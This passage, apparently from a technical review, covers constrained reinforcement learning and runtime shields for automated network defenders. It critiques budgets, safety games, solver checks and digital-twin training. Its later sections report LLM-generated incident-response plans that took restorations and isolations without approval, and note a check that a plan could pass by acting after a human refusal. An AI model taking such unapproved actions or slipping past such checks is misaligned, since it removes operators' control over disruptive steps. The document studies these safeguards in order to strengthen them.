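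H-MARL Expert sends the simulator about 37 Restores per episode, so its average is within Silva's downtime budget of 50, though it was not trained to meet that budget. Nobody has reported how it would do on the other two budgets, or how many of its episodes exceed 50 Restores. Its score shows that a defender can protect this network well while averaging fewer than 50 Restores, so a limit of 50 might barely reduce a well-trained defender's performance.

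Silva's agents had little time to learn, as each main run lasted 200 episodes, or 100,000 steps. In KEEP's training code, progress is expected to level off after about 2,000 updates, and Rice and colleagues found that each update uses five episodes, which makes about 10,000 episodes. The 600 episodes in Silva's table equal three runs of 200, so the averages appear to include episodes in which the agents were still learning. Silva's finding that unconstrained learners always break the budget may hold only for agents at this early stage.

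The costs are also rough stand-ins for real disruption. The downtime budget treats a laptop and a server alike, and it counts every Restore that agents submit, even though the simulator discards those submitted while an agent is busy. The random agents submitted 426 Restores per episode. Each Restore takes five turns, so running them all would have taken 2,130 of the five agents' 2,500 turns. But random agents choose other actions most of the time, so many of those Restores probably never ran.

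The false-positive count can be too low because, after a single alert on any machine an agent monitors, a Restore on any other machine it monitors is not counted as a false positive, even if that machine is healthy.

In a simulator, the example firm could train its agent under a budget for user-hours lost to mistaken responses. A running counter on the live network would have to include all disruption, whether or not the response was justified.

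### Whether the price or the block did the work

Silva did not test the penalty weights and the blocking rule separately. ACD³-GAT's training procedure applies the block from the first episode, so if the rule works as described, the total cannot exceed 54 Restores. The downtime penalty weight can then rise by at most 0.04 in one update, compared with 3.05 in the worked example. ACD³-GAT averaged 48.2 Restores, which is under budget, so this weight probably stayed close to zero throughout. An average this close to the limit would also fit an agent that keeps restoring machines until the block stops it.

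The same reasoning applies to C-MAPPO-GAT if its block was active during training. Its much lower average could come from the false-positive budget, which blocks further Restores without a visible alert once the agents have made ten. Switching off the block in a simulator and counting the Restores again would test whether an agent has learned restraint.

The block may not always have worked as described. Silva also tested ACD³-GAT with a second model that predicts whether an action will lead the agents to break a budget within 100 steps. In 100 episodes, this reduced downtime violations to 5 per cent. But the agents made an average of 105 firewall changes per episode, and the published rules should have blocked almost every change after the 20th.

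ACD³-GAT's action screen gives each machine a risk of 0.5 for a process alert and 0.5 for a network alert, then estimates how each type of action would change that risk. For example, Restore cuts a machine's risk to 5 per cent of its previous value, and Remove cuts it to 30 per cent. The screen then spreads the remaining risk to neighbouring machines for two rounds, averages it over the zone, and subtracts the action's penalty.

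In a zone where one server has both kinds of alert, Silva's formula gives an average risk of 0.176 if the agent waits, 0.053 after Remove and 0.009 after Restore. Restore lowers the risk by only 0.044 more than Remove does, so a downtime penalty of 0.05 is enough for the screen to select Remove. The formula ignores whether the intruder has root access, although Remove fails against root access under the earlier CAGE rules. The penalty is measured in reward points, which run into thousands, while the risk is always between 0 and 1, so at a penalty of 3 the screen would never choose Restore over an action with no penalty.

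When the policy proposes a type of action that the screen does not rank first, the screen replaces it. In effect, a formula with hand-set numbers determines the type of action, and the learned policy influences only the target. ACD³-GAT's poor return may therefore reflect those numbers more than anything the agent learned.

The design also includes an "AskHuman" check meant to hand difficult decisions to a person. Silva ran it for 30 episodes and got the same results as without it, a mean return of −7,901 and 36.8 Restores. The check was supposed to trigger when the probability of the policy's most likely action fell below a threshold, but the threshold was zero, so this could never happen. Another trigger required a standard deviation above 0.7 among risk scores between 0 and 1, which is impossible with more than two scores. The only remaining trigger was a spent budget, and that made the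 agent sleep. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about human approval.

### Why an average limit does not bind a single episode

Lagrangian training adjusts its penalty according to the batch's average use of the budget, so it controls the average at best. ACD³-GAT, for example, averaged 48.2 Restores against a limit of 50 but exceeded the limit in about one episode in seven. Similarly, the example firm would meet its limit of 10 user-hours a month on average if it had eleven months without disruption and one month with 120 user-hours.

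*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a cost budget of 25. A policy has a cost of zero in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within budget, although one episode in ten exceeds the budget fourfold. A second policy with a cost of exactly 10 in every episode has the same average, so the price update is the same for both.

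A builder could instead limit the probability of exceeding the budget. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) does this with an inequality that needs only the mean and standard deviation of the cost. The inequality guarantees that no more than 5 per cent of episodes exceed 50 Restores if the mean is at least 4.36 standard deviations below 50. With a standard deviation of 8, the mean could be at most 15. This limit is cautious because it has to hold for every possible distribution of costs.

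A limit on probability ignores how far the bad episodes go over. Suppose two defenders each exceed 50 Restores in 5 per cent of episodes, but one makes 51 in those episodes and the other makes 400. Both have the same rate of violations. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) recommends conditional value at risk for this reason. For a cost $C$ and a worst share $\alpha$, one way to write it is

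$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\, du$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of episodes do not exceed. With 100 test episodes and $\alpha = 0.05$, it is simply the average of the five most costly. The result is 51 for the first defender and 400 for the second. Keeping it below 50 ensures that at most 5 per cent of episodes go over 50, and also limits how bad those episodes can be on average.

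Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms that limit average cost on simulated robots that had to reach targets without entering hazards. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Stricter constraints, including some based on CVaR, eliminated most of the robots' reward before they brought the worst episodes within budget. In other tasks, where robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit, several methods brought the worst episodes within budget and kept the reward high. Even an ordinary Lagrangian method did so when it trained with a lower budget than the real one.

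Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on how often a policy produces episodes that are both safe and successful. Before adding a CVaR limit, a builder of a network defender could count how many episodes with few Restores also stopped the attack. If the agent uses few Restores only in episodes where the attacker achieved little anyway, a stricter limit may just teach it to do nothing.

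Silva applies CVaR to low returns, not to high disruption. The method is meant to give the worst episode in each batch of eight more weight in training, but the published formula subtracts the extra term instead of adding it, so that episode gets 10 per cent less weight. A separate agent that trained only on the worst episodes, with no budgets, made 430 Restores per episode.

Including the remaining budget in the policy's input also helps. Without it, an agent's observations at step 400 may not show whether the team has made 5 Restores or 49. ACD³-GAT receives this information but still exceeded its budget more often than C-MAPPO-GAT, which doesn't receive it. Tetteh and Fleming found that providing the remaining budget did not fix the worst episodes in their hazard task.

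Some budgets apply at every moment instead of over an episode. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) describes a defender that must keep its resource use under a cap at each step and is also penalised for changing its defences abruptly. The example firm's cap of two laptops isolated at once is one such limit. Under that cap alone, the agent could still isolate all 40 laptops over a week, so the firm needs its monthly limit as well.

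An attacker may try to use up any kind of budget with false alarms before the real attack. Training under a budget also does not prevent violations while the agent is learning, and it does not provide the proof of safety that some shields do.

### Availability limits in TOLERANCE

A constrained problem can be solved exactly if it is small enough. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) describes TOLERANCE, a system that runs the same web service on several servers. Clients accept an answer only when enough replicas agree on it. The system needs four replicas to tolerate one failed or hijacked replica while another is being restored. With this redundancy, restoring a healthy replica by mistake is much less disruptive, because the others keep the service running.

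Each replica has a controller that decides whether to restore it or wait, balancing quick recovery from intrusions against frequent restorations. As in Hammar and Stadler's earlier stopping problem, the best policy restores the replica once the estimated probability of an intrusion passes a threshold. The proof of this assumes, among other things, that high-priority alerts become more likely during intrusions. The builder can also require restorations at fixed intervals, regardless of alerts. The threshold rises as the next scheduled restoration approaches, since an intruder would soon lose access anyway.

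A second controller decides when to add a replica. It keeps the average number of healthy replicas, and so the expense, as low as possible while the service stays available for at least a chosen share of the time. This is a constrained Markov decision process, and a linear program solves it without any trial and error. The unknowns are the shares of time $\rho(s, a)$ that the system spends with $s$ healthy replicas while the controller takes action $a$. Availability is the sum of the shares in which enough replicas are healthy, so the limit becomes a simple inequality:

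$$\sum_{s \ge f+1} \sum_a \rho(s, a) \ge \epsilon_A$$

Here $f$ is the number of failures the service can tolerate and $\epsilon_A$ is the required availability. The shares must also add up to one, and the system must enter each state as often as it leaves it. Hammar and Stadler solved problems with up to 2,048 replicas in under two minutes.

The best policy is a random mixture of two threshold rules. For example, the controller might always add a replica when three or fewer are healthy, never add one when five or more are healthy, and add one with a fixed probability when four are. Always adding one at four might add more replicas than necessary, while never adding one at four might miss the availability target.

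Randomness can matter in learned policies too. Operators may want a deployed agent to always take its most probable action so that it behaves predictably, but this can change how much of its budget it uses and how well it performs. When Rice and colleagues ran KEEP this way, its average loss rose from 187 to 552 points.

Hammar and Stadler tested TOLERANCE on real servers against ten types of intrusion, with one decision a minute. In a test with three initial replicas and a restoration scheduled every 15 minutes, the service was available 99 per cent of the time, and the controllers began recovering from an intrusion after 1.4 minutes on average. With the schedule alone, availability was 97 per cent and the delay was 6 minutes. With no restorations, availability was 8 per cent. The faster response required restorations in 9 per cent of time steps, compared with 6.5 per cent under the schedule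 alone.

They also compared PPO with methods that search directly for the best thresholds. With a scheduled restoration every five steps, one such search took about a minute and matched the exact solution, with an average cost of 0.12. PPO took 28 minutes and reached 0.18. When a problem has a known structure, using that structure may therefore work better than training a general-purpose policy.

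TOLERANCE applies its availability limit to the number of replicas, not to the decision to restore one. Only the weight on restorations in the objective and a cap on simultaneous restorations limit how often they happen. Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that an attacker could trigger too many restorations by flooding the system with false alerts, and that performance depends on an accurate model of how alerts relate to intrusions. The approach also needs replicas, but the example firm has only one file server, so restoring it stops everyone's work however well the threshold is set.

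Hammar's thesis, which followed six months later, addresses some of these weaknesses. It recasts TOLERANCE as a game against an attacker who chooses when to act, rather than one who strikes with a fixed probability. In a later chapter, on a different intrusion problem, the defender starts with an attacker model that may be wrong and revises it as new observations arrive.

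## Checking each action before it is carried out

A simple mask allows or blocks an action based on the present state of the network. A shield also accounts for what the attacker could do next, and blocks any action that would let the attacker force a breach of a safety rule later. It treats the policy as a black box, so the same shield can check a neural network or a hand-written playbook.

Testing alone can miss situations in which a policy fails. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to steer around obstacles and examined the five best. None collided in 100 random trials, but a formal search found inputs that would make each one crash.

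### How a shield is built

The builder supplies a safety rule and a model of what the network, the defender and the attacker can do. A program turns the rule into an automaton, a small machine that processes events and stores only enough information to detect a violation. For the rule "the file server is never encrypted", the automaton needs only two states, "not yet" and "broken". A rule such as "no more than two shutdowns" needs a counter.

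The program then combines the automaton and the model into a safety game. Each position records the condition of every machine, whose turn it is and the state of the automaton. The defender wins by never reaching a position where the rule is broken.

To find out where the defender can win, the program works backwards. It starts with the set $L_0$ of positions that break the rule and enlarges it in rounds:

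$$L_{i+1} = L_i \cup \{\text{attacker positions with some move into } L_i\} \cup \{\text{defender positions with every move into } L_i\}$$

Each round adds to the losing set any attacker position with at least one move into the set and any defender position whose actions all lead there. When a round adds nothing, the remaining positions form the winning region. The shield is a table that lists, for each defender position in that region, the actions that stay inside it.

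A reduced version of the example firm has one laptop and the file server. On its turn, the attacker can break into the laptop, move from there to the server, or encrypt the server once it controls it. The defender can wait or isolate the laptop, which shuts out an intruder who has not yet moved to the server.

| Round | Position added to the losing set | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Server encrypted | The rule is broken |
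| 1 | Intruder on the server, attacker to move | The attacker can encrypt it |
| 2 | Intruder on the server, defender to move | Waiting and isolating the laptop both lead to the position above |
| 3 | Intruder on the laptop, attacker to move | The attacker can move to the server |
| 4 | None | The defender can still isolate the laptop |

The shield permits only isolation when an intruder is on the laptop, but permits either isolation or waiting when there is no intruder. A check of only an action's immediate effect would allow waiting in both cases, because the server would still be intact after the defender's turn.

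### A network of five hosts

*Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) applies this method to a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. Each host is clean, compromised without the defender's knowledge, detected as compromised, isolated or destroyed. A forgotten VPN setting lets an intruder bypass the web server and go from the gateway to the workstation.

The defender must follow two rules. The database and the backup server must never both be compromised or destroyed at the same time, and at least three hosts must be neither isolated nor destroyed. The attacker may use Destroy at most twice, and failed attempts count.

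The five hosts have $5^5 = 3{,}125$ combinations of conditions. Multiplying by 2 for the turn, 6 for the states of the two defender rules and 4 for the attacker's counter gives 150,000 positions. In 100,000 of these, at least one defender rule is already broken, so they are losing positions. Tracing backwards adds 19,238 losing positions in the first round, then 6,392, 256 and 384 in the next three, which leaves a winning region of 23,730 positions. The starting position is in this region, so the defender can keep both rules for ever against any attacker who respects the limit.

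The published sample play begins with an intruder on the gateway:

| Move | Gateway | Web server | Workstation | Database | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Compromised | Clean | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Attacker spreads to the workstation | Compromised | Clean | Compromised | Clean | Clean |
| Defender monitors the workstation | Compromised | Clean | Detected | Clean | Clean |
| Attacker spreads to the database | Compromised | Clean | Detected | Compromised | Clean |
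| Defender isolates the database | Compromised | Clean | Detected | Isolated | Clean |
| Attacker destroys the workstation | Compromised | Clean | Destroyed | Isolated | Clean |

Three hosts are still active at the end, so neither rule is broken. But the attacker has one Destroy left and could use it on the gateway, leaving only two active. The defender has to bring a host back first, either by reconnecting the database or by repairing the workstation. The shield therefore blocks the defender's other 23 actions, including waiting.

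### Keeping the rules while losing the network

Hsain and Almuhammadi also solved four variants of this game and found that the defender can follow the rules from the start in all five versions. They then trained a defender and an attacker against each other within the shield's limits, rewarding the defender for clean hosts.

| Version | Winning region | Share of defender actions the shield permits | Hosts kept clean |
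|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23,730 | 72% | 53.9% |
| Many more links between hosts | 23,310 | 71% | 22.7% |
| VPN bypass removed | 23,858 | 73% | 80.7% |
| No limit on Destroy | 20,526 | 46% | 47.5% |
| Two active hosts are enough | 33,966 | 82% | 77.9% |

The second and third versions differ only in their links, with 13 in one and 5 in the other. Their winning regions differ by 548 positions, yet the defender kept about one host in five clean with 13 links and about four in five with 5 links. Extra links let the attacker spread faster without giving the defender any new response. The attacker can infect a host in one move, but the defender needs two moves to clean it, one to isolate it and another to reconnect it in a clean state.

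A defender can satisfy these rules with a poor strategy. It isolates the backup server on its first turn and never reconnects it, so the first rule always holds. It then repairs any host that the attacker destroys and otherwise waits. The attacker can destroy only one host per turn, so at least three of the other four stay active. But the attacker can still occupy all four, including the database, and copy any data on them without either rule being broken.

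This strategy works however the hosts are connected, which explains why the certificate never distinguished one layout from another. Hsain and Almuhammadi generated another 90 layouts at random, and all were defensible too. The size of the winning region is also a weak guide, since it includes positions that cannot occur, such as one with three clean hosts, two destroyed hosts and a Destroy count of zero.

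The percentages of clean hosts depend on the learners. Results varied little across the ten training runs of each version, but both sides still made one move in ten at random in the measured episodes. A better defender might keep more hosts clean in the heavily linked network. The comparison still shows that the VPN bypass is worth removing, which the certificate alone could not show.

One remedy is a stronger rule that also enforces liveness, meaning that something good must eventually happen. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) built shields of this kind in *Follow the STARs* and tested them on a simulated robot, with a setting that controls how strongly the shield pushes towards the goal. On a network, the rule might require the defender to eventually clean every compromised host. Such a rule sets no deadline, so the defender could leave a host compromised for a year and still satisfy it.

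A deadline would be more useful, but it needs more memory. Suppose the defender must deal with each compromised host within ten turns. A counter from 0 to 10 for each of the five hosts would multiply the number of positions by $11^5$, raising it from 150,000 to about 24 billion.

### How quickly the game grows

Even without deadlines, each extra host multiplies the number of positions by five. Under the same rules, the 13 hosts of CAGE 2 would produce about 59 billion positions, and the example firm's 42 machines would produce about $10^{31}$. Hsain and Almuhammadi solved their five-host game almost instantly on a laptop, but no computer could list every position for the firm.

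Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the full list by analysing, while the agent is running, only the situations it could reach in the next few steps. They tested the method on a two-player version of the game Snake. The shield can miss dangers further ahead, and there is no upper limit on how long a calculation may take. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend it only where the agent can safely wait for the answer, which rules out the laptop example because waiting lets the attacker win.

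Another approach divides the problem into parts. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) calculates separate winning regions for smaller models, and *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) also builds shields from smaller pieces. The firm could have a small shield for each laptop, but a rule such as "isolate no more than two laptops at once" depends on all 40 laptops and would have to be handled separately.

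Checking every action can also slow the agent down. In one of Corsi and colleagues' tests, a shield made the agent 31 to 40 times slower but changed only 5 to 11 per cent of its actions. To reduce the delay, they prove in advance where the policy is safe and run the shield only elsewhere. A defender that acts every five seconds may be able to tolerate the delay, but one that filters individual packets could not.

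### Checking actions with a constraint solver

A constraint solver can check one action without listing every position. *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) describes an early learned defender with this kind of check built in. The method, CSRL, combines PPO with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and numerical conditions.

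Suppose the agent wants to switch on more intrusion detectors. The solver looks for a set of detectors that stays within the energy limit and gives every device its required minimum. If none exists, the agent does not carry out the action. The policy receives a penalty and chooses again in the same time step, so it learns from the rejected action without trying it on the network. After an approved action runs, a second check compares its actual effects with further limits and penalises any breach.

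Dutta and colleagues tested CSRL in simulated industrial networks of 100 and 200 devices. The agent adjusted the number of active detectors and the risk score at which it reimaged a device. The attacker won if it compromised half the devices, which happened in fewer than 1 per cent of runs. The agent usually removed the attacker within 100 time steps. Agents with the first check earned between 17 and 70 per cent more reward than agents without it, depending on the attacker and the network.

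Those results give little information about disruption. The solver checked energy use and detector coverage before each action, but the limit on reimaging healthy devices was left to the second check, which could only penalise the agent after the damage was done. Dutta and colleagues say the solver guarantees that all requirements are met, but it cannot guarantee a limit that is checked only after the action. They also do not report how often the agent reimaged healthy devices.

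CSRL also checks each action on its own, whereas a safety game accounts for the attacker's possible replies. In the laptop example, a solver that checked only whether the server was intact after the defender's turn would allow the defender to wait.

### Later checks on automated responses

More recent work often checks a language model's proposed response against a rule. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) gave two models 200 real incidents from a financial organisation's security team and asked each for a response plan. A program then compared the plans with written policy and removed 466 actions that lacked approval: 431 host restorations and 35 isolations.

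Putting the same policy in the prompt was unreliable. It reduced the share of plans that broke a rule from 54 to 47 per cent for GPT-5.2, but raised it from 36 to 87 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The separate check applied the rules the same way to both models.

Barbieri and colleagues report that removing actions did not reduce how many of the human analysts' actions the plans covered. This result was almost guaranteed, because for each type of action, the number removed exactly matches the number the analysts had not taken. The incidents also never triggered the rules about mandatory actions and their order, so the main results cover only approvals.

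*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks a language model's whole plan before any part of it runs. A program converts the plan into a graph of possible steps and tests it against rules such as "confirm the host before isolating it". If the plan fails, the program shows the model a sequence of steps that breaks the rule, and the model can try again. One of the rules requires the plan to isolate the host, so a plan that does nothing fails.

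CaMeLoT accepted a safe plan and caught all seven unsafe versions that Nikolaou and colleagues had written, one for each rule. It also caught the unsafe plans that a language model wrote in four other tests. The tests were small, and the rule "Human approval before strong action" is weaker than its name suggests. It requires only that the plan ask for approval first, so a plan that isolates the host after a refusal would still pass.

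Simpler checks can limit what a deceived model can do. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), the model can only choose from a fixed set of response types and supply details such as an IP address. Other software validates those details and runs only programs on an approved list. This would stop an attacker from slipping a destructive command into the model's output, but the model could still supply a correctly written address for the wrong machine, such as the payroll server.

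Lyu, Yu and Catudal (2026), in *Safeguard*, deal with that problem by placing rules for known-good traffic over a learned firewall, so that a mistaken alert cannot block that traffic. *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense* (2026) checks changes to the safety settings instead. PPO agents respond to attacks while a language model proposes new settings for them, and these settings take effect only if they satisfy hard limits. None of these checks calculates a winning region against an attacker.

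### When the defender cannot see the intruder

A shield needs the network's current position as input. Hsain and Almuhammadi assume that both sides see everything, even though one of their host conditions is that the defender is unaware of the intruder. The shield can use this condition to require the defender to act on an intrusion the defender has not detected. Monitor has no practical value in their game, because the defender can isolate a hidden intruder as easily as a detected one.

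*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes a shield, a program that checks each action using only the information available to the agent. The shield keeps a list of every state that fits the observations so far, and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. It does not weigh states by probability, so a state with a 0.1 per cent chance counts as much as one with a 99 per cent chance.

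This could be extremely restrictive for network defence. If a clean laptop and a compromised one look the same, the shield in the laptop example would always require isolation. The firm would then have to isolate all 40 laptops, which the agent is meant to avoid. A perfectly reliable inspection, such as Analyse in CAGE 2, could show that a laptop is clean, but the attacker might break in on the next turn.

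### When the attacker does not follow the model

Suppose the attacker in the laptop example has a stolen password and can log in to the file server directly. The shield would allow the defender to wait when there is no intruder, because in its model every attack must begin on the laptop. By the time the defender can respond, the intruder is on the server and no available action will save the server.

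Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that restricting the attacker can never shrink the winning region. An unrealistic restriction can therefore make a network look safer than it is. Real intruders have no limit on Destroy, and removing that limit from the model reduced the winning region by 3,204 positions. The model also limits the attacker to one action per turn.

The attacker's strategy can determine whether the defender is guaranteed to win. *Secure-by-synthesis network with active deception and temporal logic specifications* (2020) describes a network game with 259 states in which the defender uses a decoy. The defender could guarantee a win when the attacker mistook the decoy for an important host and followed a predictable strategy, but not when the attacker made the same mistake and chose some moves at random.

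A monitor can warn operators that the model may no longer fit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2024) proposes a monitor that detects when a CAGE 2 defender's behaviour differs from what its designers expected. An alarm could prompt a switch to a simpler defence, but it would not restore a guarantee based on wrong assumptions about the attacker.

### When no action is safe enough

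A strict shield has no action it can permit once the network is outside the winning region. The same happens when rules conflict, for example if one requires isolating the database and another forbids it. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) includes 79 test episodes in which no permitted route led to the goal, so a correct shield had to let the task fail. Refusing to act may be harmless for an agent that books travel, but in network defence it leaves the intruder in place. The builder therefore has to choose a fallback, such as taking the least risky action or calling an operator.

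Another option is a probabilistic shield, which allows some risk. Könighofer and colleagues compare each action with the safest one available and block any that are much riskier. This always leaves at least one action, though in a bad position even that one may be likely to fail. They also found that policies trained with a shield often behaved less safely once it was removed than policies trained without one, so the shield has to stay on after training.

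Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. If each permitted action has a 1 per cent chance of losing the file server, 100 such actions together have a 63 per cent chance. Heck, Macák and colleagues prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) that no shield can both guarantee a limit on total risk and leave unchanged every policy that already meets the limit.

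The proof uses two equally likely situations. In each, one action is harmless and the other always leads to failure, and the rule allows failure in at most half of all runs. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one situation satisfies the rule, but one that takes it in both always fails. The shield has information only about the situation that has arisen, so it cannot determine which policy it is checking. To guarantee the limit, it has to block some policies that would have stayed within it.

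The shields developed by Heck and colleagues guarantee that the limit holds and gradually allow more actions as they process records of past decisions, though a permissive shield can need a very large number of records. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also gives a formal guarantee, both during and after training, provided the builder knows the probabilities that affect safety. In network defence, these include the chance that an attack will succeed, which nobody knows for an exploit that has not yet appeared.

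There is little evidence of how such shields would perform in network defence. Hsain and Almuhammadi found that defenders built for the CAGE challenges relied on softer methods, such as reward penalties and Lagrangian training. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a shield to Open RAN, a design for mobile phone networks, but uses it to maintain service quality. When an action might break a limit, the shield can replace it with an earlier decision that worked in similar conditions. In network defence, an intruder can learn to recognise a repeated response and change the attack to defeat it.

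## Learning without damaging a live network

An agent can finish training with a safe policy after doing a great deal of harm on the way. Safe exploration is the stricter aim of keeping harm within limits while the agent is still learning. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy in training episode $t$, $J_C$ its expected harm and $B$ the limit. A safe final policy needs to meet the limit only in the last episode, $T$:

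$$J_C(\pi_T) \le B$$

Safe exploration has to meet it in all of them:

$$J_C(\pi_t) \le B \quad \text{for every } t = 1, \dots, T$$

Training under a budget aims at the first condition, because the agent exceeds the budget until the penalty for a Restore has risen enough to change its behaviour. Suppose an agent starts at 355 Restores an episode, the average for one of Silva's unconstrained agents, and falls steadily to its budget of 50 over 200 episodes. The final policy is within budget, but by then the agent has made about 30,500 more Restores than the budget allowed, which does no harm in a simulator.

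A shield can enforce a limit from the first step of training, but only against the attacks in its model. For other attacks, the main protection is choosing where to train the agent.

### What trial and error would cost

Suppose the example firm's agent learns from scratch on the live network, with no mask or shield, and makes one decision every five minutes of the ten-hour working day. It can analyse, isolate or restore each of the 40 laptops and the file server, or wait, which makes 124 actions. An untrained policy picks them about equally often, so in the first day's 120 decisions it takes each one about once.

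Isolating every laptop loses 20 user-hours, and reimaging every laptop loses 120. Isolating the file server loses another 20, and restoring it loses 160. The total is 320 user-hours, or a full eight-hour day for 40 people. Some outages would overlap, and the agent would improve with practice, but the firm's limit is 10 user-hours a month.

At one decision every five minutes, the 2.5 million steps that Bates and colleagues used would take 24 years of continuous operation. A decision every five seconds would shorten the training, but an untrained agent would then make sixty times as many mistakes a day.

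The agent would also have almost no chance to learn what stops an intruder, because a live network may produce false alarms every day but only one real intrusion a year. To give it practice, somebody would have to attack the firm's network on purpose.

### Places to practise

| Where the agent learns | Possible harm during learning | Main cost | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract simulator | None | Minutes or hours of computing | Broad strategy, if causes and effects match the real network |
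| Emulated network | None if nothing connects it to the live one, since the attacks use real exploits | Building it, and waiting while it runs in real time | Commands, delays and alerts from real software |
| Digital twin, a copy of one particular network | As for an emulated network | Measuring the network and updating the copy whenever it changes | That network's layout and alert patterns |
| Recorded logs | None until the policy starts to act | Collecting enough records of responses and their results | Responses that staff have often used |
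| Live network | Lost work and missed attacks | User-hours and constant supervision | Everything, until the network changes |

In *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*, Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024) trained agents to protect an unmanned ground vehicle. They used a simple simulator for training and the vehicle's own, slower simulator to check and adjust the agents. The simple simulator ran 1.8 million training steps in about 23 minutes. The vehicle's simulator runs in real time and takes one to two minutes per episode, so 1,000 episodes would take 17 to 33 hours.

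Hicks and colleagues accept a crude simulator as a starting point, provided the builder checks its observations, actions and outcomes against real or emulated machines. They are more wary of custom simulators of moderate realism, which can add needless complexity and still fail to match the network. Another option is to pair a fast simulator with a more realistic emulator, as in CAESAR, which Frazer-Nash (2024) describes as a combined system for moving agents from one to the other.

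A learned model of the network, such as the one Du and Kiekintveld used, also reduces the time an agent has to spend on slow machines. The agent still needs some real experience to build the model, and it has to get that experience from one of the places in the table.

### A digital twin with 64 nodes

*Scalable Learning of Intrusion Response through Recursive Decomposition* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) gives one of the most complete accounts of learning with a digital twin. Hammar and Stadler copied an organisation's 64-node infrastructure in software containers, with emulated switches, network delays and packet loss. Scripts simulated the clients and ran real exploits against the nodes. The defender could move a node to another zone, redirect or block its traffic, shut it down, or revoke access to it.

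They first ran the twin for 10,000 steps of 30 seconds each, about three and a half days, and counted the intrusion alerts at every node. From these counts they estimated how many alerts each node produces with and without an intruder. A fast simulator then drew its alerts from those estimates while the attacker and the defender learned against each other. On the twin, 2.5 million training steps would have taken more than two years.

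Finally, Hammar and Stadler ran the learned strategies on the twin, where the strategies performed almost as well as in the simulator. They did not try the strategies on the infrastructure itself "due to safety reasons", but say the close match gives them confidence in how the strategies would perform there.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the simulator's alert counts came from the twin. The test compares a model with its own source, so it would not reveal an error that both share. For example, the twin's clients arrive at a steady average rate and choose services at random, whereas an office has busy mornings and nightly backups. Most alert counts in the twin were below 300 with or without an intruder, but higher counts were more common during intrusions. A defender trained on those counts could therefore mistake a backup that triggers many alerts for an attack.

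The model also assumes that every defensive action removes the intruder from the node, even redirecting the node's traffic. On a real machine, malware would normally survive a redirect. A builder could test both assumptions without risk to users by comparing the twin's alerts with a few weeks of alerts from the real network, and checking in the twin whether the malware is still running after each response.

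### Learning from records

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of records, each containing an observation, the action somebody took and what happened next. The agent takes no actions during training, so training cannot harm the network. However, the records contain no results for responses that nobody tried.

Suppose the firm's administrator has isolated laptops 200 times, with an average benefit of 4 points, and restored the file server twice, with an average benefit of 9. A simple learner would prefer restoring the server on the strength of two cases. A cautious one subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from the average benefit $\hat{V}(a)$ of each action:

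$$\hat{V}(a) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n(a)}}$$

where $n(a)$ is the number of records and $c$ sets the degree of caution. With $c = 10$, isolation scores 3.3 and the server restore 1.9, so the learner now prefers isolation.

This correction doesn't help when the log omits the reason for a decision. If the administrator restored the server only after a colleague phoned to report encrypted files, the log shows a few alerts followed by a successful Restore. The agent may learn to restore the server whenever those alerts appear.

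It is also hard to estimate from old logs how well a new policy would perform. The usual method gives more weight to incidents in which the new policy would have been more likely than the administrator to take the recorded actions. If the policy is twice as likely to take each of ten recorded actions, that incident gets a weight of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, so a single lucky case can dominate the estimate.

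Security teams keep plenty of data on attacks, but offline learning also needs records of the responses and their consequences. The labelled traffic on which Zhang and colleagues tested C-MADF, for instance, can teach an agent to recognise an attack but doesn't show what happens after the agent isolates a server. Researchers can generate the missing records by simulation. In *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, Cheah, Stone and colleagues built a simulator of a military truck convoy partly to produce training data. Simulated data can cover every response as often as the builder likes, but it reproduces any errors in the simulator.

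### Two parts of the simulation-to-reality gap

Hicks and colleagues divide the simulation-to-reality gap into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, including its users and attackers, and the real one. The modelling gap arises when the builder turns the network into a decision problem by choosing the observations, actions, rewards and time steps. Training on the live network would remove the virtualisation gap, but a badly chosen reward or time step would do as much damage as in simulation.

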